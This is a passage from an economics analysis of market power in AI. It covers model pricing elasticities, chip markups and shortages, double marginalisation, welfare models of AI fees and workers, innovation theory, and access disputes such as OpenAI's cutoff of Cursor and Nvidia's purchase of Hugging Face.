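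Demirer and colleagues (2025) also estimated price elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11. Under Lerner's rule, an elasticity of 1.11 implies a margin of 90%. The elasticities come entirely from open-weight models, so it is a coincidence that this margin is close to the price gap between open-weight and closed models.

The economists had 32,539 daily records of the price a host charged for an open-weight model and the number of tokens the host processed. They compared hosts running the same model so that the price differences wouldn't reflect differences in model quality. For the figure of 1.11, they also adjusted for each host's usual level of use and for changes in the model's overall popularity. The result measures how much business a host of a Llama model, for example, loses to other hosts when it raises its price. They couldn't make this comparison with closed models, which cost almost the same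 wherever customers buy them.

A margin of 90% is implausible for companies that host a model anyone can download. The estimate of how much customers respond to price is probably too low because it measures their response to daily price changes, and customers who would switch hosts within a month may not switch the next day. OpenRouter also chooses the host for some customers, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from its software. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, and the abstract of the 2026 journal version doesn't mention them.

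The elasticity of demand for AI as a whole would also be the wrong number to use in Lerner's rule. It should be smaller, as Demirer and colleagues point out, because customers can't escape a general price rise by switching. With two developers in the numerical market, a 1% price rise reduces total use by about 0.9%. But each developer supplies only half of the units, so the same number of units is about 1.75% of its own sales. Its margin is therefore 1/1.75, or 57%. The market's elasticity would give a margin of 114%, which would require the cost of running the model to be negative.

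*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, includes closed models but has the same difficulty. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 groups, such as one developer's flagship models, and tracked their weekly use from August 2025 to February 2026. The average elasticity was 0.78, too low for Lerner's rule. It rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market, but the market's true size can't be determined from OpenRouter's data. A group's average price can also fall without any model's price changing, because customers switch to a cheaper model in the group.

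Lisk's other result was less sensitive to the assumptions. When the price of one closed group rose by 10%, use of another closed group rose by about 1.3% on average, but use of an open-weight group rose by less than 0.1%. Open-weight models seem to put little pressure on the prices of closed models, at least over a few months and among OpenRouter's customers.

Other evidence suggests that customers don't treat models as interchangeable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that many applications on OpenRouter used several models at once, and that some new models attracted new users while others replaced existing models. He concluded that developers could keep some pricing power. Demirer and colleagues found that most of Microsoft's cloud customers that used more than one model still gave over 90% of their work to a single one. So firms can easily try a rival's model, but most don't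 move much of their work to it. Closed developers probably have market power, although none of these elasticities is a good measure of how much.

### What $24.8 billion in savings would mean

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for cases on OpenRouter in which customers used a closed model even though an open-weight one was cheaper and scored better on tests. They estimated that switching would have saved these customers between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform.

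OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled up their result using three estimates of the whole market's size: $35.1 billion from Menlo Ventures' survey, $42.7 billion from Google's published token volumes, and $60.4 billion from OpenAI's estimated revenue from selling model access. The resulting savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion, based on the Menlo survey.

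That figure is the extra money that existing AI customers pay one company when they could pay less to another, so it isn't a deadweight loss. In the numerical market, the monopolist's customers pay 24 for four units that cost 8 to supply, and the difference of 16 is the nearest equivalent to Nagle and Yue's savings. The deadweight loss comes from the other four units, which nobody buys, so it can't be measured from existing purchases.

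Some of the $24.8 billion may not be an overcharge. Nagle and Yue compare only prices and test scores, and they acknowledge that customers may care about other things. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) mentions fears that an untrusted host or a foreign model will leak data, ignorance of cheaper models, and the habit of buying from established companies. A hospital that pays extra to protect its patients' records gets something in return if the closed developer really is safer, but one that pays extra only because it doesn't know about a cheaper model is overpaying.

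An open-weight model's test score is also an imperfect guide to the quality a customer will get. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared six open models across hosts and found that the same model's quality could vary sharply from one host to another. One host's version was almost normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. A higher price usually bought faster answers, but it didn't reliably buy better ones. Customers therefore need to test hosts to find a good one, and the $24.8 billion figure doesn't include the cost of that testing.

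The estimate also assumes that prices would stay the same after everyone switched. Hosts of open-weight models would need far more chips and would probably raise their prices. Closed developers would lose revenue that now pays for training.

### Market power or a shortage of chips

High prices and unmet demand can arise without market power. Suppose many developers compete in the numerical market, but there are only enough chips to supply 4 units. Customers bid the price up to 6, so price and output are the same as under monopoly, even though the developers aren't withholding any supply. A chip serving one customer could earn 6 by serving another, so the true marginal cost is 6 and the Lerner index is zero. The 16 that customers pay above the running cost goes to whoever controls the scarce chips, which may be a chip designer or a cloud company.

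More chips would lower the price in a shortage, but a monopolist that already had enough chips to supply 8 units would have no reason to sell more if it got more chips. It might use the extra chips for training, so an outsider couldn't tell the two situations apart by looking for idle machines. Market power can also lead to a shortage, because developers reserve chips long in advance and one with market power may reserve fewer than customers would pay for.

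There are signs of a real shortage in 2026, such as the 30% rise in chip rental prices that Epoch AI reported in May. Demirer and colleagues also found a hint of limited capacity in their 2025 data, where hosts of open-weight models tended to run more slowly when they had more work. But the price per token that Ramp's customers paid fell 21% in October 2026, which doesn't suggest that the shortage was getting worse, though the customers may have moved to cheaper models.

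Closed developers rarely change their list prices, so a sudden increase in demand is likely to cause slower answers or tighter usage limits. But a usage limit can also be part of a pricing strategy. In the example with the bank, the small plan stops at 2 units, although a start-up would pay 3.5 for a third unit that costs only 2 to supply. The developer has plenty of chips and sets the limit to keep the bank on the large plan.

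The timing of a limit may help to distinguish a shortage from price discrimination. A limit that tightens at busy hours suggests a shortage, while one that always applies to the cheapest plan looks more like price discrimination. Anthropic charges Pro subscribers separately for Fable 5.2, which fits price discrimination but would also be a sensible way to direct scarce chips to the customers who pay most. Its restriction of Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations has a separate explanation, which is that the model has weaker safeguards.

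Developers' finances give a rough idea of their margins. If half of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill went on answering requests, about $5 billion of its expected $13 billion in revenue was left, a margin of just under 40% before research and training. This calculation combines estimates from different sources and omits other costs of serving customers. It also includes the cost of answering free users, so the margin on paying customers was probably higher.

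OpenAI's continuing losses don't show that it lacks market power. In the numerical market, if training cost 8 instead of 5, each of two developers would charge a margin of 57% and still lose about 0.9.

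## How markups on chips, computing and models reach other firms and workers

A developer's marginal cost is mostly the price of compute, which includes the markups of chip designers and data-centre owners. When the developer adds its own markup, the customer pays a markup on a markup, which economists call double marginalisation.

### Why two monopolies are worse than one

Each unit in the numerical market costs 2 to supply. Suppose this is the cost of making the chips, and one chip company sells them to one developer that has no other running costs. If the chip company charges c per unit, the developer's most profitable price is (10 + c)/2, and it buys enough chips for (10 − c)/2 units. The chip company therefore makes a profit of (c − 2) × (10 − c)/2, which is highest when c is 6. The developer then pays 6 per unit and charges 8.

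| | One firm owns both stages | Two separate monopolists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price | no sale | 6 |
| Final price | 6 | 8 |
| Units sold | 4 | 2 |
| Combined profit before training | 16 | 12 |
| Customers' surplus | 8 | 2 |
| Deadweight loss | 8 | 18 |

This arrangement hurts both companies as well as their customers. Each sale the developer gives up to keep its price high costs the chip company 4, and the developer has no reason to consider that loss. A third monopolist, such as a cloud company renting out the chips, would raise the final price to 9 and halve sales again.

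Customers also gain little when chips become cheaper to make. If the chip company's cost fell from 2 to 1, it would cut its price by 0.5, and the developer would cut the final price by 0.25.

Competition between developers removes only their own markup. If many identical developers bought chips at 6 and had no training costs to recover, the final price would fall from 8 to 6. Customers could still pay a monopoly price even though no developer had market power.

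### When contracts or common ownership remove the second markup

A single owner would treat the chips as costing 2 and charge customers 6. A contract can lead to the same price. If the chip company charges 2 per unit plus a fixed fee of 10, the developer sells 4 units at 6 and keeps a profit of 6 after the fee. The chip company makes 10 instead of 8, and the customers' surplus rises from 2 to 8. The developer can now pay for training that costs 5, which its earlier profit of 4 couldn't cover.

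An agreement to buy 4 units for 18 in total would work equally well. AI companies make large commitments of this kind. For example, Nvidia (2025) announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Whether such a deal removes the second markup depends on its terms. A developer that still pays a high price for each additional chip has a reason to buy too few.

Fixed fees are harder to use when demand is uncertain, because the developer owes the money even if customers don't come. They also leave the chip company's own market power intact. With two developers and a chip price of 2, competition would lower the final price to 4.7. But the chip company can earn more by charging 4 per chip and collecting the developers' profits through fees, which brings the final price back to 6.

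A small ownership stake in a customer does little to lower the final price. Nvidia's investments in other companies reached $109.7 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), though not all of these companies buy its chips. If the chip company in the example owned 10% of the developer, it would gain slightly from the developer's sales, so it would cut the chip price from 6 to 5.8, and the final price would fall by only 0.1.

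None of these arrangements creates more chips. If there were only enough chips to supply 2 units, the final price would be 8 no matter who owned the two stages.

### Nvidia's margin and market share

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's accounts show 75% for the previous quarter. At these margins, the company charges an average of about $4 for every $1 of direct cost.

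A gross margin resembles the Lerner index, but it uses average cost, includes Nvidia's graphics cards for games, and leaves out research. Leaving out research makes little difference, since Nvidia still keeps 67% of its revenue after operating expenses, including research, according to Asianet Newsable's figures. Nvidia's direct costs also include the markups of TSMC and the memory makers, so the price exceeds the underlying cost of making a chip by even more than the gross margin indicates.

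Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chips range from about 70% to 86%, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, an automated summary. It attributes an 81% figure for 2026 to the research firm IDC. The share depends on whether one measures revenue or the number of chips, and on which chips one includes.

Revenue share overstates how much computing power the seller with the largest markup supplies. Suppose two companies ship the same amount of computing power, one at a price of 4 per unit and the other at 1.5. The first company has 73% of the revenue but supplies half the computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, mainly because of its TPUs. Nvidia's share of computing power is therefore probably lower than its share of sales.

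Nvidia's market share also varies by country. In China it has fallen below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (2026), as American export restrictions limited supply and the Chinese government pushed data centres towards domestic chips. In its latest forecast, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

### The chips that Google and Amazon design

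Google and Amazon can avoid Nvidia's markup by designing their own chips, but they still pay other markups in the supply chain. Google, for example, pays partners such as Broadcom to supply its TPUs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values the chips at what Google pays those partners.

Other developers benefit too if they can buy these chips. Google is supplying chips for data centres that Anthropic is building in New York, Texas and elsewhere, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy*. Amazon's chief executive said its Trainium chips brought in "multiple billions" in revenue in 2025. *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%*, a page by the electronics-design software company Altium, puts Amazon's custom-chip business at an annual rate of $10 billion in 2026. Nvidia sold more than ten times that amount to data centres in a single quarter.

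A small rival can still hold down the leader's price. If the developer in the numerical example could get equivalent chips from the rival for 4, the monopolist couldn't charge more than 4. The final price would fall from 8 to 7, even if the developer never bought a chip from it.

Nvidia's accounts so far show little sign that cloud companies' own chips are pushing down its prices. Its sales to the biggest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, grew by 71% in a year, while its sales to other data-centre customers grew by 195%. The cloud companies may be replacing some Nvidia chips with their own, or the other customers may have started from a lower base. But Nvidia's gross margin has stayed near 75%. Rivals put little pressure on prices during a shortage if they have no spare chips to sell.

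### How much of the margin reflects scarcity

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, described demand in November 2026 as "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Some of Nvidia's margin may therefore come from scarcity. Who collects the extra money depends on which input is scarce.

The clearest shortage is in memory, where Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate production and new factories take years to build. The research firm TrendForce expects memory and storage chips to make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, as United Daily News (2026) reported. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory.

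The memory makers are gaining at Nvidia's expense. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026) reports that Kress expected Nvidia's gross margin to fall to 71% or 72%, then recover to 72% or 73% as the company's price increases took effect. For example, a chip that sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 has a 75% margin. If memory adds $4 to the cost, the margin falls to 71%. Raising the price by $4 brings it back to 72%, but restoring 75% would take a price of $116. The forecast therefore suggests that Nvidia plans to pass on the extra cost without its usual markup. The actual cost increase is probably larger than in this example, because Dagens PS's *Nvidia varnar* (2026) describes reported server price rises of more than 15% for some large customers.

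A shortage of advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one component, limits the number of finished chips, which raises their price. If the packaging company doesn't raise its fee, the chip designer keeps the gain.

A shortage of electricity should reduce demand for chips, since a data centre has no use for chips it can't power, but it also makes efficient chips more valuable. If a site's power supply is fixed, a chip that produces twice as many answers per watt doubles what the site can sell. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that its Blackwell chips did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

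Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of its margin comes from scarcity. Scarce memory can't be the main explanation, because it is lowering the margin, and Nvidia's adjusted gross margin was already 75.5% in fiscal 2025. Nvidia expects its margin to stay above 70% while its revenue grows by about 75% in fiscal 2028. If its supply grows at a similar rate, market power probably accounts for a large part of the margin, although demand could grow just as quickly and keep supply scarce.

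### How fees for AI affect a whole economy

Many of those who pay these markups are businesses that use AI to produce other goods and services. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) uses a theoretical model to trace how an AI supplier's market power affects those businesses, their customers and their workers.

In their model, a country imports AI from one foreign supplier. The country has two sectors, neither of which exports. One sector, which could be cafés and care homes, doesn't use AI. The other has many firms with slightly different products, such as local accounting services. Each of these firms chooses whether to adopt AI. A firm that adopts it replaces all its unskilled workers but still needs some skilled ones.

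The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of AI, comparable to a price per token. It also charges an access fee that each firm pays however little it uses, comparable to a minimum payment in an annual contract.

The usage fee raises each firm's marginal cost, and the firm adds its own markup on top, which results in double marginalisation across the whole sector. If the elasticity of demand for each firm's product is 3, its most profitable price is 1.5 times its marginal cost. Each $1 that the fee adds to marginal cost then raises the product's price by $1.50.

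The access fee leaves marginal cost unchanged but reduces the number of firms that can survive. Suppose customers spend 300 on the sector's products, and a third of that, 100, is left after marginal costs. If each firm has a domestic fixed cost of 1, then 100 firms can survive. An access fee of 1 doubles the fixed cost, so only 50 can. The remaining products cost the same as before, but customers have half as many to choose from. In the model, this is as bad for them as a price rise of 41%, so AI would have to cut marginal costs by 29% to make up for the lost variety.

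The supplier's profits then leave the country. The 50 surviving firms send 50 abroad in access fees, on top of their usage fees. The domestic fixed costs in the model are licence fees paid to households, and these fall from 100 to 50. Households have less to spend, so still more firms close.

Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one equation:

Welfare with AI / welfare without it = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

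Here m is a firm's marginal cost and Y is national income, each before (0) and after (1) AI arrives. α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, σ is the elasticity, F is the domestic fixed cost and φ is the access fee. The three terms represent cheaper production, lost variety and the change in income. The expression can be less than 1, which would mean the country would have been better off without AI, even though AI made production cheaper.

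The assumption about profits fits a country that buys all its AI from abroad better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton argue that it is still a useful approximation when the profits go to domestic companies but don't spread through the economy. The access fee may currently matter less than the usage fee, because a start-up can buy tokens without signing a large contract.

### When displaced workers lose twice

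Athey and Scott Morton show why a higher price for AI may not help the workers it displaces, even though it makes them cheaper by comparison. A call-centre worker who earned $20 an hour might lose her job to AI and find work in a café, where competition from other displaced workers holds her wage down to $16. If the AI supplier then raises its fee and the things she buys become 5% more expensive, her $16 buys only what about $15.20 did before. She doesn't get her old job back, because AI is still cheaper than hiring her.

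This double harm occurs only if firms keep using AI after the fee rises and workers spend enough on those firms' products for the higher prices to hurt them. It is most likely when skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the sector without AI. If they mainly work together, the higher fee can help the unskilled, because the sector using AI shrinks and releases skilled workers who make unskilled workers more productive.

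The supplier can raise its fees only to the point at which firms would give up AI. Suppose a firm has a marginal cost of 10 without AI, and with AI it spends 2 per unit on skilled workers plus the usage fee. If the domestic fixed cost is 1, the elasticity is 3 and wages are held constant, the highest usage fee firms will accept is 10/√(1 + φ) − 2.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
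| 1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3 |

A supplier charging an access fee of 1 and a usage fee of 5.1 cannot raise either fee. If the government bans access fees, the supplier can raise the usage fee to 8. If the government caps the usage fee at 3, the supplier can raise the access fee to 3. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

Their result also limits the usefulness of the fixed fee that solved double marginalisation between one chip company and one developer, because in their model the fee drives some buyers out of business.

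### What a company that valued welfare would charge

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what such a company should charge if it had a monopoly over an AI that could do human work. They modify Lerner's rule:

(P − MC)/P = M/elasticity

M is 1 for a company that cares only about profit and 0 for one that charges marginal cost. In general,

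M = 1 − μ + D + S

μ is the value the company places on an extra dollar for the average household, compared with a dollar of its own profit. When a higher price moves a dollar from customers to a company with a μ of 0.5, the company counts a gain of only 50 cents. D reflects inequality. It is positive if the AI competes mainly with poor workers and negative if it competes mainly with rich ones. S reflects the company's wish to avoid cutting anyone's wages, and it is never negative. D and S both become less important as AI use grows, because the benefits of wider access keep growing with use while the harm to wages levels off.

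In the numerical example, a monopolist with an M of 0.5 would charge 4.7, the same price that two developers would charge if they cared only about profit. Its profit would fall by 1.8, from 16 to 14.2, and its customers would gain 6.2. But if training cost 16, the monopolist could no longer pay for it. Lehr and Restrepo's model has no training cost, so it doesn't address this problem.

They apply the rule to 525 occupations, using American census data from 2017 to 2021. For each occupation, they imagine an AI that can do the work at half the cost of a human. They assume that the work has an elasticity of 3 and that 4% of the affected workers move to other jobs each year. They set μ at 0.5 for the companies with social aims, and take the weights for rich and poor households from the American tax system.

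| What the company values | Markup over cost at first | Markup after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid ones | 20% |

These markups are percentages of cost, so a 50% markup corresponds to a Lerner index of one-third, far below Nvidia's gross margin. The profit-maximising markup rises over time because the AI faces less competition as workers leave the occupation.

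Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company that values welfare should price closer to marginal cost. Much of this follows from setting μ at 0.5, which alone halves the Lerner index that the rule gives at any elasticity. A less obvious result, which comes from the data, is that concern about inequality hardly changes the price. It adds 0.1 percentage points to the markup in the lowest-paid jobs and subtracts about one point in the highest-paid. Cashiers, for example, live in households at the 42nd percentile of income on average, and many of the poorest households have no earnings, so protecting cashiers' wages is a poor way to help the poorest.

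Concern about stable wages matters more. A company that valued only profit and stability would at first charge more than a pure profit-maximiser.

This conflicts with Athey and Scott Morton's account of how AI prices affect workers. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, AI and people sell the same service, so a higher price for AI raises the wages of those still doing the job. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the employer has already replaced the workers, and a somewhat higher fee doesn't change that. A firm that can easily send more calls to its human staff is closer to Lehr and Restrepo's model, while one that has closed its call centre is closer to Athey and Scott Morton's. In both papers, cheaper AI is still better when a monopolist controls the price, because high prices harm everyone who buys the products.

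Lehr and Restrepo also argue against taxing AI to protect jobs, since a monopolist already restricts its use. Their argument is weaker when several developers compete, because prices are then closer to cost and the effects on workers matter relatively more.

The paper discloses that Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper's advice to charge less would cost Anthropic some profit, but its case against taxing AI would suit any developer. It leaves out catastrophic risk and limits its conclusions to AI that poses no existential danger. If each use of a model carried an expected harm of 1 to outsiders, the right price in the numerical example would be 3, even if profit were given no weight.

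## Whether concentration slows innovation

In the numerical example, a monopoly triples the price. At the rate the price of GPT-4-level models has fallen, prices take less than four months to fall by two-thirds. If concentration delayed progress by four months, customers would lose about as much as they do from the monopoly markup. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether concentration slows progress at all.

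### What an invention is worth to a monopolist

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a competitive firm would gain from an invention that lowers costs. Suppose a new way of running models cuts the marginal cost in the numerical market from 2 to 1. A monopolist would lower its price from 6 to 5.5, and its profit would rise from 16 to 20.25, a gain of 4.25. In a competitive market, where everyone else still has a cost of 2, the inventor could charge just under 2, supply all 8 units and earn 8. If every seller could use the invention freely, the price would fall to 1 and society would gain 8.5.

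If the invention cost 6 to develop, it would be worth having, and an inventor in the competitive market would pay for it. The monopolist wouldn't, because it already earns 16 with the old method, and most of what it earned with the new one would only replace that profit.

Google may be an example of concentration slowing innovation. Korinek and Vipra point out that Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but that Google reached the top group of developers only later. Google earned most of its money from search, so it had less to gain from a chatbot than OpenAI, which had no search business to lose. But Korinek and Vipra also write that the rapid rise of language models surprised Google, which would explain the delay equally well.

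Joseph Schumpeter had argued the opposite in 1942, that large firms with market power drove progress because profit pays for research and the hope of profit motivates it. Arrow's inventor still needs some protection, because if rivals copied the invention at once, the price would fall to 1 and the inventor would never recover the 6. Arrow and Schumpeter can therefore both be right that an inventor needs market power after the invention, but they disagree about whether having it beforehand helps.

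Copying is a concern in AI because a developer can train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Existing profits seem less essential to innovation. Google can pay for research out of its advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with investors' money.

### When a leader invests to keep rivals out

Arrow's monopolist faces no threat of entry, but in 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered one that does. Suppose a start-up will make the invention if the established firm doesn't, and the two will then compete by choosing quantities. The start-up, with a cost of 1, would earn 11.1, and the established firm, with a cost of 2, would earn 5.4. If the established firm gets the invention first, it remains a monopolist and earns 20.25. Because one monopolist earns more than two competitors do together, the invention is worth more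 to the established firm (20.25 minus 5.4, or 14.8) than to the start-up (11.1), and the established firm will spend more to get it.

The same reasoning can lead a firm to buy an invention and never use it. If the start-up's method also cost 2 per unit, it would be no better than the old one, but the monopolist would still pay up to 8.9 to avoid sharing the market.

Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that uncertainty can reverse the result. When nobody knows how long a breakthrough will take, a leader that hurries may only replace its existing profits sooner, while a challenger has none to lose. The challenger then invests more, at least if the invention is good enough to take over the whole market. Both conditions hold in frontier AI, where the lead has changed hands often enough for every leader to feel threatened and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

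### The inverted U

In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors studied the relationship between competition and innovation in 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, across 17 industries. They measured innovation by the companies' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by the average profit margin in each industry. Innovation was highest where the margin was about 5%, and lower in industries that were more or less competitive than that. To check whether competition was causing the difference, they used policy changes such as privatisations and the opening of the European single market.

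They explained the curve by how close rivals are to each other. The table uses the numerical market to show why closeness matters, giving one developer's gain from cutting its cost from 2 to 1 when it has a single rival.

| | Developers choose quantities | Developers undercut each other on price |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling ahead of a rival whose cost is 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Catching up with a rival whose cost is 1 | 3.6 | 0 |

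Fierce competition makes a lead more valuable, but it makes catching up pointless, because two equally advanced developers would make no profit. More competition speeds up research when competition is mild, since rivals are then often equally advanced and each gains more by pulling ahead. Once competition is fierce, one developer is usually ahead and the others have little reason to chase it.

The leading AI developers' models have been close in performance. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024 the top-ranked model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one on a given request. On Aghion's account, competition between such close rivals should encourage research.

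Placing AI on the curve is much harder. OpenAI loses money after research costs, which would put it at the extreme competitive end, but its margin over running costs is roughly estimated at just under 40%, which would put it far past the peak on the less competitive side. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in an industry that keeps many of its methods secret. And the curve may not be general, since Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation when he repeated the analysis with American data in 2013.

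### Why a race can waste research

More research is not always better. Suppose the prize for an invention is 8, any team can make it for 2, and each team that enters has an equal chance of finishing first. Four teams will enter, because each then expects to win 2, which just covers its cost. Together they spend 8 on an invention worth at most 8.5 to society, when one team could have made it for 2.

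Extra research teams are less wasteful if research can fail. If each team has an independent 50% chance of success, adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%. Extra teams also help if they try different methods or finish much sooner. But when two developers would release similar models a month apart, spending that only changes which of them is first does little for customers, and the developers may save time by cutting safety testing.

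A race can also produce too little research. If rivals could copy the invention within weeks, the prize might be 1 instead of 8, and no team would spend 2 on it. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013, using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001, that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. This suggests that firms on average do too little research. Frontier developers could plausibly spend too much on being first with the next model and too little on ideas that anyone could copy.

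### When a supplier gains from cutting off a customer

Many AI products come from companies that build on another developer's model, and those companies can innovate only while they have access to it. Foreclosure occurs when a supplier denies or worsens access to an input that its rivals need.

A supplier often has no reason to shut out a start-up that builds on its model. Suppose the monopolist in the numerical market sells its own coding tool at 6 and earns 16. A start-up uses the same model to make a tool worth 1 more per unit to every customer. If the monopolist charges the start-up 6.5 per unit for access, the start-up can sell 4 units at just under 7. The monopolist then earns 18, compared with 16 if it shuts the start-up out.

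This argument fails if the supplier can't charge that customer more, for instance because it sells access at a published price. Suppose a developer earns $4 a month in access fees for each subscriber to a rival's tool and $10 for each subscriber to its own. Cutting off the rival pays if more than 40% of the rival's subscribers move to the developer's tool. If the rival can switch to another model and keep more than 60% of its subscribers, the developer loses money.

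It also fails if the customer could become a supplier. If access helped the start-up build an equally good model, the monopolist's profit would eventually fall to 7.1, so the monopolist would give up 2 now to prevent that.

Anthropic's earlier cutoffs seem aimed more at holding back rival suppliers than at winning over a tool's subscribers. In June 2025, it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Two months later it cut off OpenAI, which had used Claude for comparison while preparing GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which Brookings says was using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own model development. All three cases involved a rival model developer, although Anthropic was also developing its own coding tool when it restricted Windsurf.

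### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime.

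OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to distrust. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI used OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also said it had a greater responsibility to control the use of its forthcoming model, Astra.

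Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The consultancy IDC (2026) saw a commercial benefit for OpenAI, because its own coding tool, Codex, would lose a leading competitor for users who wanted OpenAI's models.

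Given the 5% figure, OpenAI probably did not expect to win many of Cursor's customers. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Fear of copying is a more convincing motive, but it is partly competitive, because a model trained on OpenAI's answers would compete with OpenAI.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use their output. Neither company disclosed the price or explained the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted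 the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI.

The reversal is evidence against the view that OpenAI was trying to destroy a rival tool. It is consistent with either a dispute over copying that a better contract could settle or a threat that OpenAI used to get better terms. The episode is still a warning to other start-ups that if they sell themselves to a model developer, they may lose access to that developer's rivals.

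Open-weight models protect companies from losing access, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But it has since told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

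Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site, which held at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

Nvidia says it wants to give more developers and institutions access to AI. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every kind of chip and cloud and that users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. This would suit Nvidia because Google and OpenAI are developing their own chips, while companies that run open-weight models still have to buy hardware.

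The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use it to harm rivals, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia could favour its own chips without breaking Huang's promise. For example, Hugging Face might offer new models in a form that runs well on Nvidia's chips months before it offers a version for AMD's. If this raised Nvidia's data-centre sales by 1%, that would add more than $4 billion a year at the current rate. But model developers could post their models elsewhere, and would have good reason to if the site became hard to use with other chips.

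A more immediate worry is how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Officials have explored whether it offered larger allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it had licensed. During a shortage, such an offer could shut out a competitor's better networking product, because customers can't easily get the main chips anywhere else.

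There has been no ruling on Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Huang resigned in November, but on 4 December Nvidia still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### Cloud companies' investments in developers

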